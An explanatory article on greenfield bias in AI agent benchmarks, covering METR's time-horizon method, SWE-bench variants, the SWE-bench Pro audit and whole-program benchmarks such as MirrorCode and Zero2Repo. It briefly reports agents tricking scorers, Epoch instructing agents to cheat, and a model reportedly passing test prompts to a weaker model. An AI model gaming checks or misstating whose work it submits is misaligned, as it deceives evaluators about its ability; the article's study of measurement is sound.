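# Greenfield bias in AI agent benchmarks and its effect on capability forecasts

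## Greenfield and brownfield work, and how task length is measured

In software engineering, greenfield work means building a system from nothing, and brownfield work means changing a system that already exists. The terms come from construction, where a greenfield site is open land and a brownfield site may have contaminated soil that complicates new building. IBM's *Term Definition* (2006) defines green-field development as "starting from scratch", as opposed to evolving an existing system. "Brownfield" entered the software vocabulary in 2008.

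The distinction matters for measuring AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps without a person steering each one. Researchers test agents on fixed sets of tasks called benchmarks, and forecasters extend the trend in the results. That trend could describe work that is easier for agents than the work being forecast if the benchmark tasks are mostly greenfield, or resemble greenfield work in the respects that matter, while most of the software work that companies pay for is brownfield. Greenfield bias is this kind of distortion.

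This concern applies most to the time horizon, a measure from the research nonprofit METR. Forecasters rely on it heavily. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer.

### Two invoicing jobs

A developer building a small invoicing tool for a shop owner opens an empty folder, picks a language and a database, and writes a program that takes a customer and a list of goods and prints an invoice with tax. A wholesaler, by contrast, needs a new tax rule added to the invoicing system it has run for twenty years. The rule may take ten lines of code, but the system calculates tax in four places, one of which contains an exception that a customer negotiated long ago. The accountants' nightly import also fails if a column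 moves, and the person who wrote the rounding code has retired.

The tax rule is probably the harder job, and at least five separate things could make it so.

The most obvious difficulty in the wholesaler's job is the old code. Whoever adds the rule has to find all four calculations and leave the system's other behaviour as it was. Working on existing code is the literal meaning of brownfield, and a test task can involve that without the other things that make the wholesaler's job hard. One of METR's tasks starts from an existing Python tool for backtesting trades, which the agent must make much faster while preserving all its functions. The task is still self-contained, because its instructions and files hold everything the agent needs.

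The wholesaler's job also depends on things nobody wrote down. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's measure, defines context as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. Its example is a bug fix by the person who maintains a software package. The maintainer remembers similar bugs and can guess the cause, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

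The age of the code doesn't reliably indicate how fully a request states what the client wants. The greenfield request "Make me something for invoices" leaves nearly everything open, while the brownfield request "Charge 7% on these goods from 1 January" leaves little open, at least on the surface.

Tasks also differ in whether a program can check the result. Brownfield work is not always harder to check, since a twenty-year-old system may come with thousands of tests, while a new project starts with none. Automatic checking seems to matter a good deal for AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group, found a recent acceleration in three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Correct answers in those fields are easy to verify, which makes the fields natural targets for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success). Epoch AI cautions that progress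 on other kinds of work may not have sped up similarly.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated METR's measurements in November 2026, provides a newer hint in the same direction. It included tasks that call for judgment, and in one of them models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Designing an evaluation is closer to greenfield work than to brownfield work. If the result is representative, agents can fail for lack of good judgment even when the task involves no old code.

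Finally, organizational constraints come from the people and rules around the code. Finance has to approve the tax rule, the change can't go live while the accountants are closing the month, and a reviewer may reject a correct patch because it ignores the team's conventions. METR's original tasks had almost none of these constraints. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that no task involved dealing with other agents, very few penalized a single mistake, and the environments typically didn't change unless the agent acted.

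A benchmark can combine these features in almost any way. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, takes its tasks from large open-source projects, so they involve a lot of existing code. But it includes only tasks that are well specified and that tests can check. Whether it counts as brownfield depends on which of the five differences one considers.

### From test scores to task length

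Each task in an agent benchmark has instructions, usually some starting files, a computer environment and a way of scoring the outcome. The agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The usual score is the percentage of tasks solved. Percentages are hard to compare across benchmarks, and they stop being informative at saturation, when the best models solve so many of the tasks that their scores no longer distinguish them. Kwa and colleagues proposed reporting human working time instead.

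To measure task length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for only the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours rather than two and a half. Where METR has no usable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite rely on such estimates.

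The agent then attempts every task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six independent runs per task, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got past the scorer without doing the task. METR scores each run as a success or a failure, and for tasks with a graded score it sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

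METR then fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t is how long the task takes a human, and $h$ and $b$ come from the fit. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The slope $b$ is the amount by which each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success, $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

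Take an agent with a horizon of two hours and $b = 0.6$. To find its 80% horizon, set $p$ to 0.8. Success is then four times as likely as failure, and

$$0.6\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39, \qquad \log_2 \frac{h}{t} \approx 2.31, \qquad \frac{h}{t} \approx 5.$$

The 80% horizon is about one fifth of the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes. On the same curve, the agent has a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task. A slope of 0.6 is realistic because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.54 and 0.69.

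The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, which is how long it takes the best models' horizon to double. This was about seven months in the original paper. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it found the exponential pattern in the data rather than assuming it.

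Individual horizon estimates are fairly uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Long tasks are also scarce. An expansion of the task suite that METR (2026) announced in January raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in May METR was still warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

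Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time might still change if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias the reanalysis could not test.

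Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, the relationship is close to the straight line that METR assumes.

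### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes task difficulty by how long people take, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Thomas Kwa observes in a January 2026 clarification note for METR that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that every shorter job can safely be handed over. The 80% horizon is only limited help here, because it is derived from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon rather than measured independently.

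An agent's success rate also varies widely among tasks near its horizon, rather than being close to 50% on each. METR gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length therefore decides many outcomes. Greenfield bias is a concern for this reason. If whatever makes the agent consistently fail some tasks is more common in ordinary work than in the suite, its horizon on ordinary work will be shorter.

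The most important clarification for brownfield work is that METR's timed workers start each task with no prior context. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories to both the maintainers and outside contractors, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's version still needed changes before anyone could merge it.

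On those figures, an agent with a two-hour horizon might have no better than even odds of completing a job that a maintainer would finish in well under two hours. The sample has contractor times for only four pieces of work, so the exact ratio shouldn't carry much weight.

### Three claims in one

Someone who says that greenfield bias spoils AI forecasts is making three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

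1. The task mix is skewed. Benchmarks contain a larger share of greenfield or self-contained tasks than the work that the forecast is about.
2. Agents do worse on what is missing. On tasks that take people equally long, they succeed less often when the work is brownfield.
3. Forecasts are wrong as a result. The dates or growth rates that people read off the trend would change if the benchmarks had the right mix.

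Counting tasks can largely settle whether the mix is skewed, if the person counting specifies which of the five differences between greenfield and brownfield work they mean. But a skewed mix does no harm if agents are just as good at the missing work.

It is harder to establish whether agents do as well on brownfield tasks as on greenfield tasks of the same length, because a task's length depends on whose time is used to measure it. In METR's experiment with its own repository, three models from 2024 did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. The same runs therefore suggest a brownfield penalty only if the maintainers' times are used. A company that wants to replace its experienced staff should presumably use the maintainers' times, while one choosing between an agent and a contractor should use the contractors' times.

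Even a real performance gap does not necessarily make a growth forecast wrong. If the brownfield horizon always stays at a quarter of the measured one, it grows at the same rate and reaches any given length two doublings later. The forecast growth rate would be wrong only if the gap widened, and a forecaster who has already allowed for the gap may have nothing to correct. Kwa and colleagues found an early sign of a steady gap in their own task suite, where agents did worse on messier tasks (those with more of the awkward features of real work) but improved on them at a similar pace.

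## What software benchmarks are made of

Counting tasks mostly settles whether a benchmark contains too little brownfield work, and the answer varies by benchmark. Tasks in the SWE-bench family, the usual benchmark for coding agents, start from an existing repository (a project's code and its history). Most tasks in the original version are small fixes with a written description. The long tasks behind time-horizon forecasts come from a different collection, which METR built to be self-contained, though some of these also start from existing code. Researchers therefore don't mostly test agents in empty folders. But these tasks tend to lack the rest of the wholesaler's job, such as the unwritten knowledge and the people who have to agree to a change.

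### What each benchmark asks for

SWE-bench builds each task from a past change to a software project. Someone filed an issue (a bug report or request) on the code-hosting site GitHub, a contributor wrote a change, and the maintainers merged it. The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the change. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, explain that the benchmark then runs tests that failed before the original change and passed after it. It also runs tests that passed both before and after, so agents have to preserve old behaviour, at least where a test covers it.

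SWE-bench Verified is a screened subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. SWE-bench Pro leaves out tasks that require edits of ten lines or fewer. *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced it, reports 1,865 problems from 41 codebases, 18 of which are private code from startups. FEA-Bench uses changes that add components such as functions or classes, and gives the agent each new component's signature (name, inputs and outputs) and a short description.

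Other benchmarks start from an empty or nearly empty codebase. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them with its own benchmark. Commit0 gives the agent the skeleton of a Python library and test feedback as it works. NL2Repo-Bench provides a specification and an empty workspace. Zero2Repo also starts from an empty workspace, but it covers six languages and sets the program's public interface in advance.

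PACE-Bench is at the opposite extreme. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) built its 43 tasks from development records in mature company repositories. Each request is a product requirements document, a business's description of what a feature must do. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, their paper, also lists change sizes for several other benchmarks, and most of the line and file counts in the table below come from it. For METR's suites, the table gives human working time instead.

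| Benchmark | Starting point | Request | Typical size | Source of tasks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Existing repository | Issue | About 15 lines, 1 file (medians) | Open source | Tests |
| SWE-bench Verified | Existing repository | Issue, screened for clarity | Mostly 1 file | Open source | Tests |
| SWE-bench Pro | Existing repository | Issue, clarified by an engineer | 107.4 lines, 4.1 files (means) | Open source and startups' private code | Tests |
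| FEA-Bench | Existing repository | New feature, with signatures | 128.5 lines, 2.6 files (means) | Open source | Tests |
| FeatureBench | Existing repository with code removed | Feature | 790.2 lines, 15.7 files (means) | Open source | Tests |
| PACE-Bench | Existing repository | Product requirements document | 1,465 lines, 15 files (medians) | Private company code | AI judge with expert-checked criteria |
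| Commit0 | Skeleton | Interface specification | A whole library | Open source | Tests |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Empty workspace | Written specification | A whole repository | Open source | Tests |
| Zero2Repo | Empty workspace | Requirements and interface | A whole repository | Open source | Hidden tests, all of which must pass |
| SWAA (METR) | A question or code fragment | Single step | 1 to 30 seconds | Written for testing | Automatic |
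| HCAST (METR) | Supplied files, sometimes an existing program | Self-contained task | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Written for testing | Automatic |
| RE-Bench (METR) | Prepared environment with starter code | Machine-learning research problem | About 8 hours | Written for testing | Automatic |
| METR's November 2026 additions | Differs by task | Longer and more open-ended tasks | Far longer than before | Written for testing | Partly by METR's staff |

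The table's line counts mix means and medians, which can differ widely for the same tasks. For example, nine changes of 15 lines and one of 935 lines have a median of 15 and a mean of 107. The typical SWE-bench Pro change is very likely larger than the typical SWE-bench one, since Pro excludes the smallest edits, but the table doesn't show that it is seven times as large, because a few huge changes could account for much of the difference. FeatureBench's figure is large partly because its builders create tasks by deleting working code and asking the agent to restore it.

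Small changes can also be representative. Harvest, another benchmark in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, uses production prompts as its requests, and its median change is 39 lines in two files, much closer to SWE-bench than to PACE-Bench. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. On PACE-Bench, the number of changed lines barely correlated with agents' scores, and the wholesaler's tax rule was only ten lines long.

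### Same label, different work

Tasks that share a label such as "bug fix" or "feature" can differ considerably. Shayanfar and colleagues looked for a benchmark to test how well agents implement features, and found that the candidates differed in the code changes they drew on and the hints they gave. To measure such differences, they ran six agents, three with Claude models and three with Qwen models, on each of 2,487 tasks from five public benchmarks, for a total of 14,922 runs between April and June 2026.

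They described each task by its reference solution, the known correct change that comes with it. Spread is how widely the change reaches across the repository's files and folders. Centrality combines the altered code's links to other parts of the program, how often developers had recently edited it, and its size and complexity. Novelty is a simple fraction:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{\text{lines added}}{\text{lines added} + \text{lines removed}}$$

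A change that only adds code scores 1, and one that replaces 20 lines with 20 others scores 0.5.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite, which both consist mainly of bug fixes, differed on all three. FEA-Bench had the lowest centrality of the three feature benchmarks, plausibly because a newly added component has little history and few other parts rely on it. Such a task may closely resemble greenfield work even though the repository is old. FeatBench is closer to the wholesaler's problem, since its tasks change existing functions without adding or deleting any, and the agent gets no implementation hints.

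The runs also provide early evidence of what agents find difficult. For all six agents, successes clustered among changes with low spread and low centrality. Successes were also common at both ends of the novelty scale, while a larger share of failures fell in the middle, where a change both adds and removes code. Those tasks may be hard because they require reworking existing behaviour.

This is only weak evidence for a brownfield penalty. The associations are modest, with Cramér's V between 0.14 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The analysis also pools benchmarks that differ in their repositories and hints, and FEA-Bench alone supplies 56% of the tasks. The analysis can't separate the effect of old code from the effect of a prompt that names the functions to write.

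A pass rate doesn't measure how much code an agent changes to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the six agents, solved 1,083 tasks. On FeatBench, its accepted changes typically touched more files, lines and functions than the reference solutions. On FEA-Bench, where the agent gets signatures, they were about the same size. An unnecessary edit doesn't lower an agent's score if the tests still pass, but in a company somebody has to review it.

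All five benchmarks use Python, and the three measures leave out ambiguous requirements, domain knowledge and organizational constraints, as Shayanfar and colleagues acknowledge. The measures capture only one of the five differences between the two invoicing jobs, the old code.

### METR's task suites

Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons rely on METR's tasks rather than on any of these benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues assembled the original 170 tasks from three sets. SWAA consists of 66 single-step tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. HCAST supplied 97 longer tasks. One, which takes a person about nine minutes, is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. Another, which takes about an hour, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems.

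The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has a larger share of HCAST tasks. METR added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15 tasks, for a total of 228, and revised 53 others. The removals and revisions mostly dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that an agent could pass by tricking the scorer.

METR describes the tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, and calls them much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work. They are not necessarily greenfield, since METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. The agent can gather the context for that debugging during the task, but it can't gather a maintainer's unwritten knowledge that way.

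METR chose these tasks to capture skills that research and software engineering require, not as a representative sample of software work, and it acknowledges updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. The choice of tasks affects the trend. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The confidence intervals overlap, and the two estimates use somewhat different sets of models, so the change in tasks may not explain the whole shift. Still, METR wasn't trying to change the balance between greenfield and brownfield work when it revised the suite, and a deliberate rebalancing could plausibly move the trend by as much.

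Some of the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 are more open-ended than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America. One is the evaluation-design task. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks test judgment rather than work on an existing system, so they address a different gap from the one critics of greenfield bias worry about.

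### Why the mix looks this way

Automatic scoring probably shapes the mix of tasks more than anything else. Researchers can analyse 14,922 runs only because nobody has to read each patch (the set of edits an agent submits). But a program can check only what someone has turned into a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this selects for clearly defined tasks over the messiness of real work. Naam criticises forecasts based on time horizons but credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it.

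Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue in more detail that coding benchmarks don't match how people now use agents. They point out that SWE-bench includes only tasks with a clearly written issue and a cleanly merged fix. The tests come from that fix, so they can depend on its particular functions and names. This is fair only if the task specification leaves the agent no real choice about how to do it. Developers often give agents looser tasks, such as designing an interface or choosing between two architectures. The tests also check only local behaviour, so an agent could pass them all while making the codebase worse in ways a reviewer would immediately reject.

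That criticism applies to greenfield benchmarks as well. Zero2Repo has to fix the names and arguments of public functions in advance so that its hidden tests can call them. Gorinova and colleagues also complain that benchmark scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the scaffold. This is a serious problem for comparing models, but it is not obviously connected to greenfield bias. All six authors work at Tessl and have built a system for coordinating coding agents, so they have some stake in shifting attention from models to the software around them.

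Benchmarks also need an identical copy of the software's environment for every run. Making one is laborious even for open-source projects. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) notes that SWE-bench relied heavily on manual work to collect tasks and set up environments to run the code, and that researchers have since begun using agents for this work. A company system is harder to copy. To test the wholesaler's tax rule properly, a benchmark would need a stand-in for the accountants' nightly import and realistic data to run through it. Liu and colleagues note that such end-to-end tests require costly reconstruction of services and data, and they used a language model as the judge.

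Benchmark builders can instead simplify the task. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined benchmarks in which agents make existing code faster. These often show the agent which part of the code to optimize or the workload it will be judged on. An engineer would normally have to find the slow part first.

METR also has to time people doing its tasks, which further limits the tasks it can use. METR says it makes tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both the agents and the people it times. Contractors who lack the maintainers' knowledge would either fail a task that depended on it or take a very long time. METR could time maintainers instead, but few people know any given codebase well, and each of them can be usefully timed on a particular bug only the first time they fix it.

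Long tasks make all of this more expensive. Three successful attempts at a 40-hour task would take about three working weeks of expert labour, plus the time spent on failed attempts. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

Benchmark builders tend to use open-source code because company code is often confidential. SWE-bench Pro includes 18 private codebases, obtained through formal agreements with startups. It publishes agents' results on them but keeps the code private, so outsiders can't inspect the tasks for flaws. Startup code is also presumably newer than the systems that an old wholesaler or bank depends on. PACE-Bench does use mature company code, but business experts had to check all 750 of its acceptance criteria, which may help explain why it has only 43 tasks.

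A drawback of open-source code is that models may have seen the solutions during training. SWE-bench Pro's builders tried to reduce this risk by choosing public projects with copyleft licences, which, according to *SWE-Bench Pro*, legally restrict commercial training on the code.

Benchmark designers are also under pressure to choose tasks that models are likely to solve soon, since a task that every model fails is as uninformative as one that every model passes. This influence is harder to document, but METR's experience suggests how it could affect the mix of tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described its suite as nearly saturated in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which meant that METR needed harder and therefore longer tasks. The post predicts that METR's staff might struggle to make enough of them. It adds that agents had already written a browser and a C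 compiler, imperfectly, though each would take a person weeks or months.

In MirrorCode and ProgramBench, agents rebuild whole programs. Such programs make convenient long tests because their behaviour is well documented, they depend little on other systems, and the existing program can serve as the answer key. The demand for longer tasks may therefore be pushing the mix of benchmark tasks towards greenfield work at the lengths that matter most to forecasts.

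Some newer benchmarks restore the half-stated requests and later corrections that most benchmarks remove. Yang and colleagues' SWE-Together, for example, reconstructs 109 tasks from recorded sessions between users and agents, with a language model playing the user. The drawback is that an agent's success then depends partly on how well the simulated user conveys what the real one wanted.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

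Tasks taken from real projects also include those projects' unresolved details. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified had design flaws and was contaminated, meaning that benchmark material was present in training data, and encouraged other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. The pass rate of leading models on Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes what the company found when it checked those tasks.

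An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the set. OpenAI estimates the share at about 30% and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, since the 445 tasks that passed the filter did not go through the deeper review.

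Some of the flaws lower scores and others raise them. An agent that did good work can fail because the tests require implementation details that the prompt never mentions, or because the prompt omits requirements that the hidden tests enforce or points towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers picked such weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

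If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Lenient tests could explain most of those points, and memorized solutions might explain some. But even if models went from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would add only 30 points, so at least 27 points of the 57-point rise must come from sound tasks. Agents got much better at this kind of repository work, but a score of 80.3% doesn't mean they have nearly mastered it.

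OpenAI attributes the flaws to how open-source projects operate. Maintainers and contributors often settle the details in long exchanges, so the issue, the merged code and the tests don't always form a task that an outsider could complete. OpenAI would prefer benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

That would make scores more trustworthy, but it could also remove some of what makes brownfield work hard. The audit tried to distinguish ambiguity that an agent can resolve by studying nearby code from missing information. Discarding tasks with missing information is fair to the agent and makes the benchmark more self-contained. The wholesaler's tax rule would probably fail such an audit, because the change can't go live while the accountants are closing the month, and that constraint appears in neither the request nor the code.

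## Scores on programs built from nothing

Benchmarks in which an agent writes a whole program avoid many of the flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. The agent's program is usually checked against an existing one, so nobody has to reconstruct what a maintainer meant. Although all of these tasks start without existing code, the best score ranges from zero on one benchmark to 88% on another, so an empty workspace is not enough to make work easy for agents. The most likely explanations for the range are the size of the program, how precisely the task specifies it, and how quickly the agent can discover its mistakes.

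### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR and launched in June 2026, tests how large a program an agent can write alone. In a MirrorCode version of the shop owner's job, the agent would get a finished invoicing program that it could run but not read. It would have to write a new program that prints the same invoices, down to the last space.

The real targets are 25 command-line programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original program with any input and observe the output. It also gets the documentation and example tests, which it can use to score its own code as it works. It has no source code or internet access, so it can't translate the original piece by piece and has to devise a structure for the whole program.

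Each target has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the agent never sees about 34% of them. If it saw them all, it could store the right answers in a lookup table. For scoring, Epoch copies the agent's code to a separate environment that lacks the original program, so the code can't call the original. A task counts as solved only if the output matches exactly on every test. Epoch also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current scaffold.

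The best-known result concerns gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, while an engineer without AI would need an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours. The top of the range is more than eight times the bottom, so the estimate is only a rough guide to the task's length.

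The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one that covers a niche command for changing date annotations. Epoch calls this near-perfect, which seems fair, but gotree, the benchmark's most famous success, is still officially scored as unsolved.

Even so, the result is better than METR's curve predicts. The longest horizon that METR considered reliable in May 2026 was 16 hours. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, the curve gives an agent with that horizon a 20% chance of completing an 80-hour task and a 4% chance of completing a 680-hour one. But Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, at $100 to $400 each time, according to the MirrorCode paper as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. Reimplementing a program is probably easier for agents, per hour of human work, than the tasks in METR's suite.

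Results on the other programs varied by model and program size. At launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the tested models rebuilt the small programs reliably, but none fully solved a large one. Across all models and attempts, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also had trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

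Epoch has since made the leaderboard harder by dropping the ten small programs. If those ten were among the 17 with a perfect run, models had a perfect run on only seven of the remaining 15. The launch scores are therefore likely to be higher than the leaderboard's. The leaderboard also uses two programming languages per program, usually Go and the much rarer Ada, and limits each attempt to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the units of text that models process).

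### ProgramBench and Zero2Repo

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) set a very similar task but produced a very different result. It gave agents a program and its documentation and required them to write a codebase that behaves the same way. In May 2026, none of the nine models tested fully solved any of the 200 tasks.

Zero2Repo gives the agent a written description of the required behaviour and an interface contract for the program's public functions, rather than a running program. Yang and colleagues, who built Zero2Repo, tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on its 17 tasks in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the company's Codex scaffold solved 15 tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the OpenCode scaffold solved 14. The two weakest combinations each solved one.

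| Benchmark | What the agent gets | Tests it can see | Best share fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | Original program to run, documentation, example tests | About two thirds | 56% (June 2026) |
| ProgramBench | Original program to run, documentation | None | 0% (May 2026) |
| Zero2Repo | Requirements document, interface contract | None | 88% (October 2026) |

Differences in model release dates affect comparisons between these scores. The two Zero2Repo leaders are newer than any model in MirrorCode's launch results, and Epoch estimates that the leading models a year before that launch would have scored only about 30% on MirrorCode. ProgramBench's score of zero applies to the models of May 2026, and later scores on it need some care. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 sent some test prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8,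 with a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. A ProgramBench score from such a test is therefore weak evidence of Fable 5's own ability.

NL2Repo-Bench uses 104 specifications that human annotators wrote for Python projects. Before scoring, it restores the original project's tests and packaging (the files that let other software install and use the code), so an agent can pass even if its own packaging is wrong. Zero2Repo makes the agent responsible for packaging as well, so scores on the two benchmarks would not be directly comparable even if the programs were equally difficult.

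### Why the scores differ

All three benchmarks in the table require an agent to pass every test, which is a harsh rule for a large program. Suppose that an agent's program has a 99.9% chance of passing any one test, and that the tests are independent. Its chances of passing 500 tests and 2,000 tests are

$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61, \qquad 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.14.$$

Real tests aren't independent, since one missing rule can break several of them, but a longer test list still gives an agent more ways to fail. The effect is large on Zero2Repo, where 134 of 306 runs (44%) passed every hidden test and another 80 passed at least 95% of them. A 95% pass mark would raise the success rate to 70%. GPT-6 Astra failed twice in Codex, passing 505 of 507 tests in one run and 308 of 320 in the other, so the lower mark would give it a perfect score there.

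The same change would barely raise scores on ProgramBench, where the best model at release passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks. On MirrorCode, models that fail typically pass 90% or more of the tests. The success rule counts many near misses as failures, but it doesn't explain why MirrorCode's scores are so much higher than ProgramBench's.

Visible tests are a better candidate. On both benchmarks the agent can use the original program to find the right output for a given input. On MirrorCode it can also see from the visible tests which inputs matter. A command-line tool may have hundreds of options that combine in odd ways, and an agent without visible tests has to guess which of them the hidden tests will cover. Visible tests also make errors easier to find, because the agent can rerun them after every change.

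However, agents don't always need to see the tests. On Zero2Repo they see none, and the best ones still solve most tasks. The written requirements seem to give them much of the information that tests would. One task is to write a parser for a configuration format. Its requirements state that the caller can supply a function for converting decimal numbers and that this function must leave whole numbers alone. The interface contract gives the exact form of the call, so an agent that follows the documents closely has little to guess when a hidden test checks that 0.1 comes through without rounding.

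Budgets also differ widely. Epoch says that many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 a task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The current leaderboard's seven-day limit would have stopped that run well before the halfway point.

Spending more money or time doesn't reliably improve results on smaller programs. GPT-6 Astra in Codex averaged about 15 minutes and less than $5 per Zero2Repo task. Opus 5.5 in OpenCode cost more than twice as much in total and solved one fewer task. Zero2Repo's two-hour limit ended 28 runs, including ten by Qwen3.8 Max and none by GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5. Another 19 runs ended without a submission, which shows that the agent failed to finish the job, not that the program was too hard.

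Those short runs also suggest that Zero2Repo's programs are much smaller jobs than gotree, so the 88% score on Zero2Repo is not evidence that newer agents could solve MirrorCode's large programs. The scaffold also affects scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 12 tasks in OpenCode rather than 15, and Opus 5.5 solved 11 in Claude Code rather than 14, though part of these differences may be luck because each task was run only once.

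Program size is hard to measure in a way that predicts difficulty. One MirrorCode target, qsv_select, only selects and reorders columns in a table, yet Clark lists it at 87,000 lines of code. That is more than five times the figure for gotree and more than the 61,000 lines for pkl, a configuration language. Presumably most of qsv_select's lines belong to a larger program that the agent doesn't have to rebuild.

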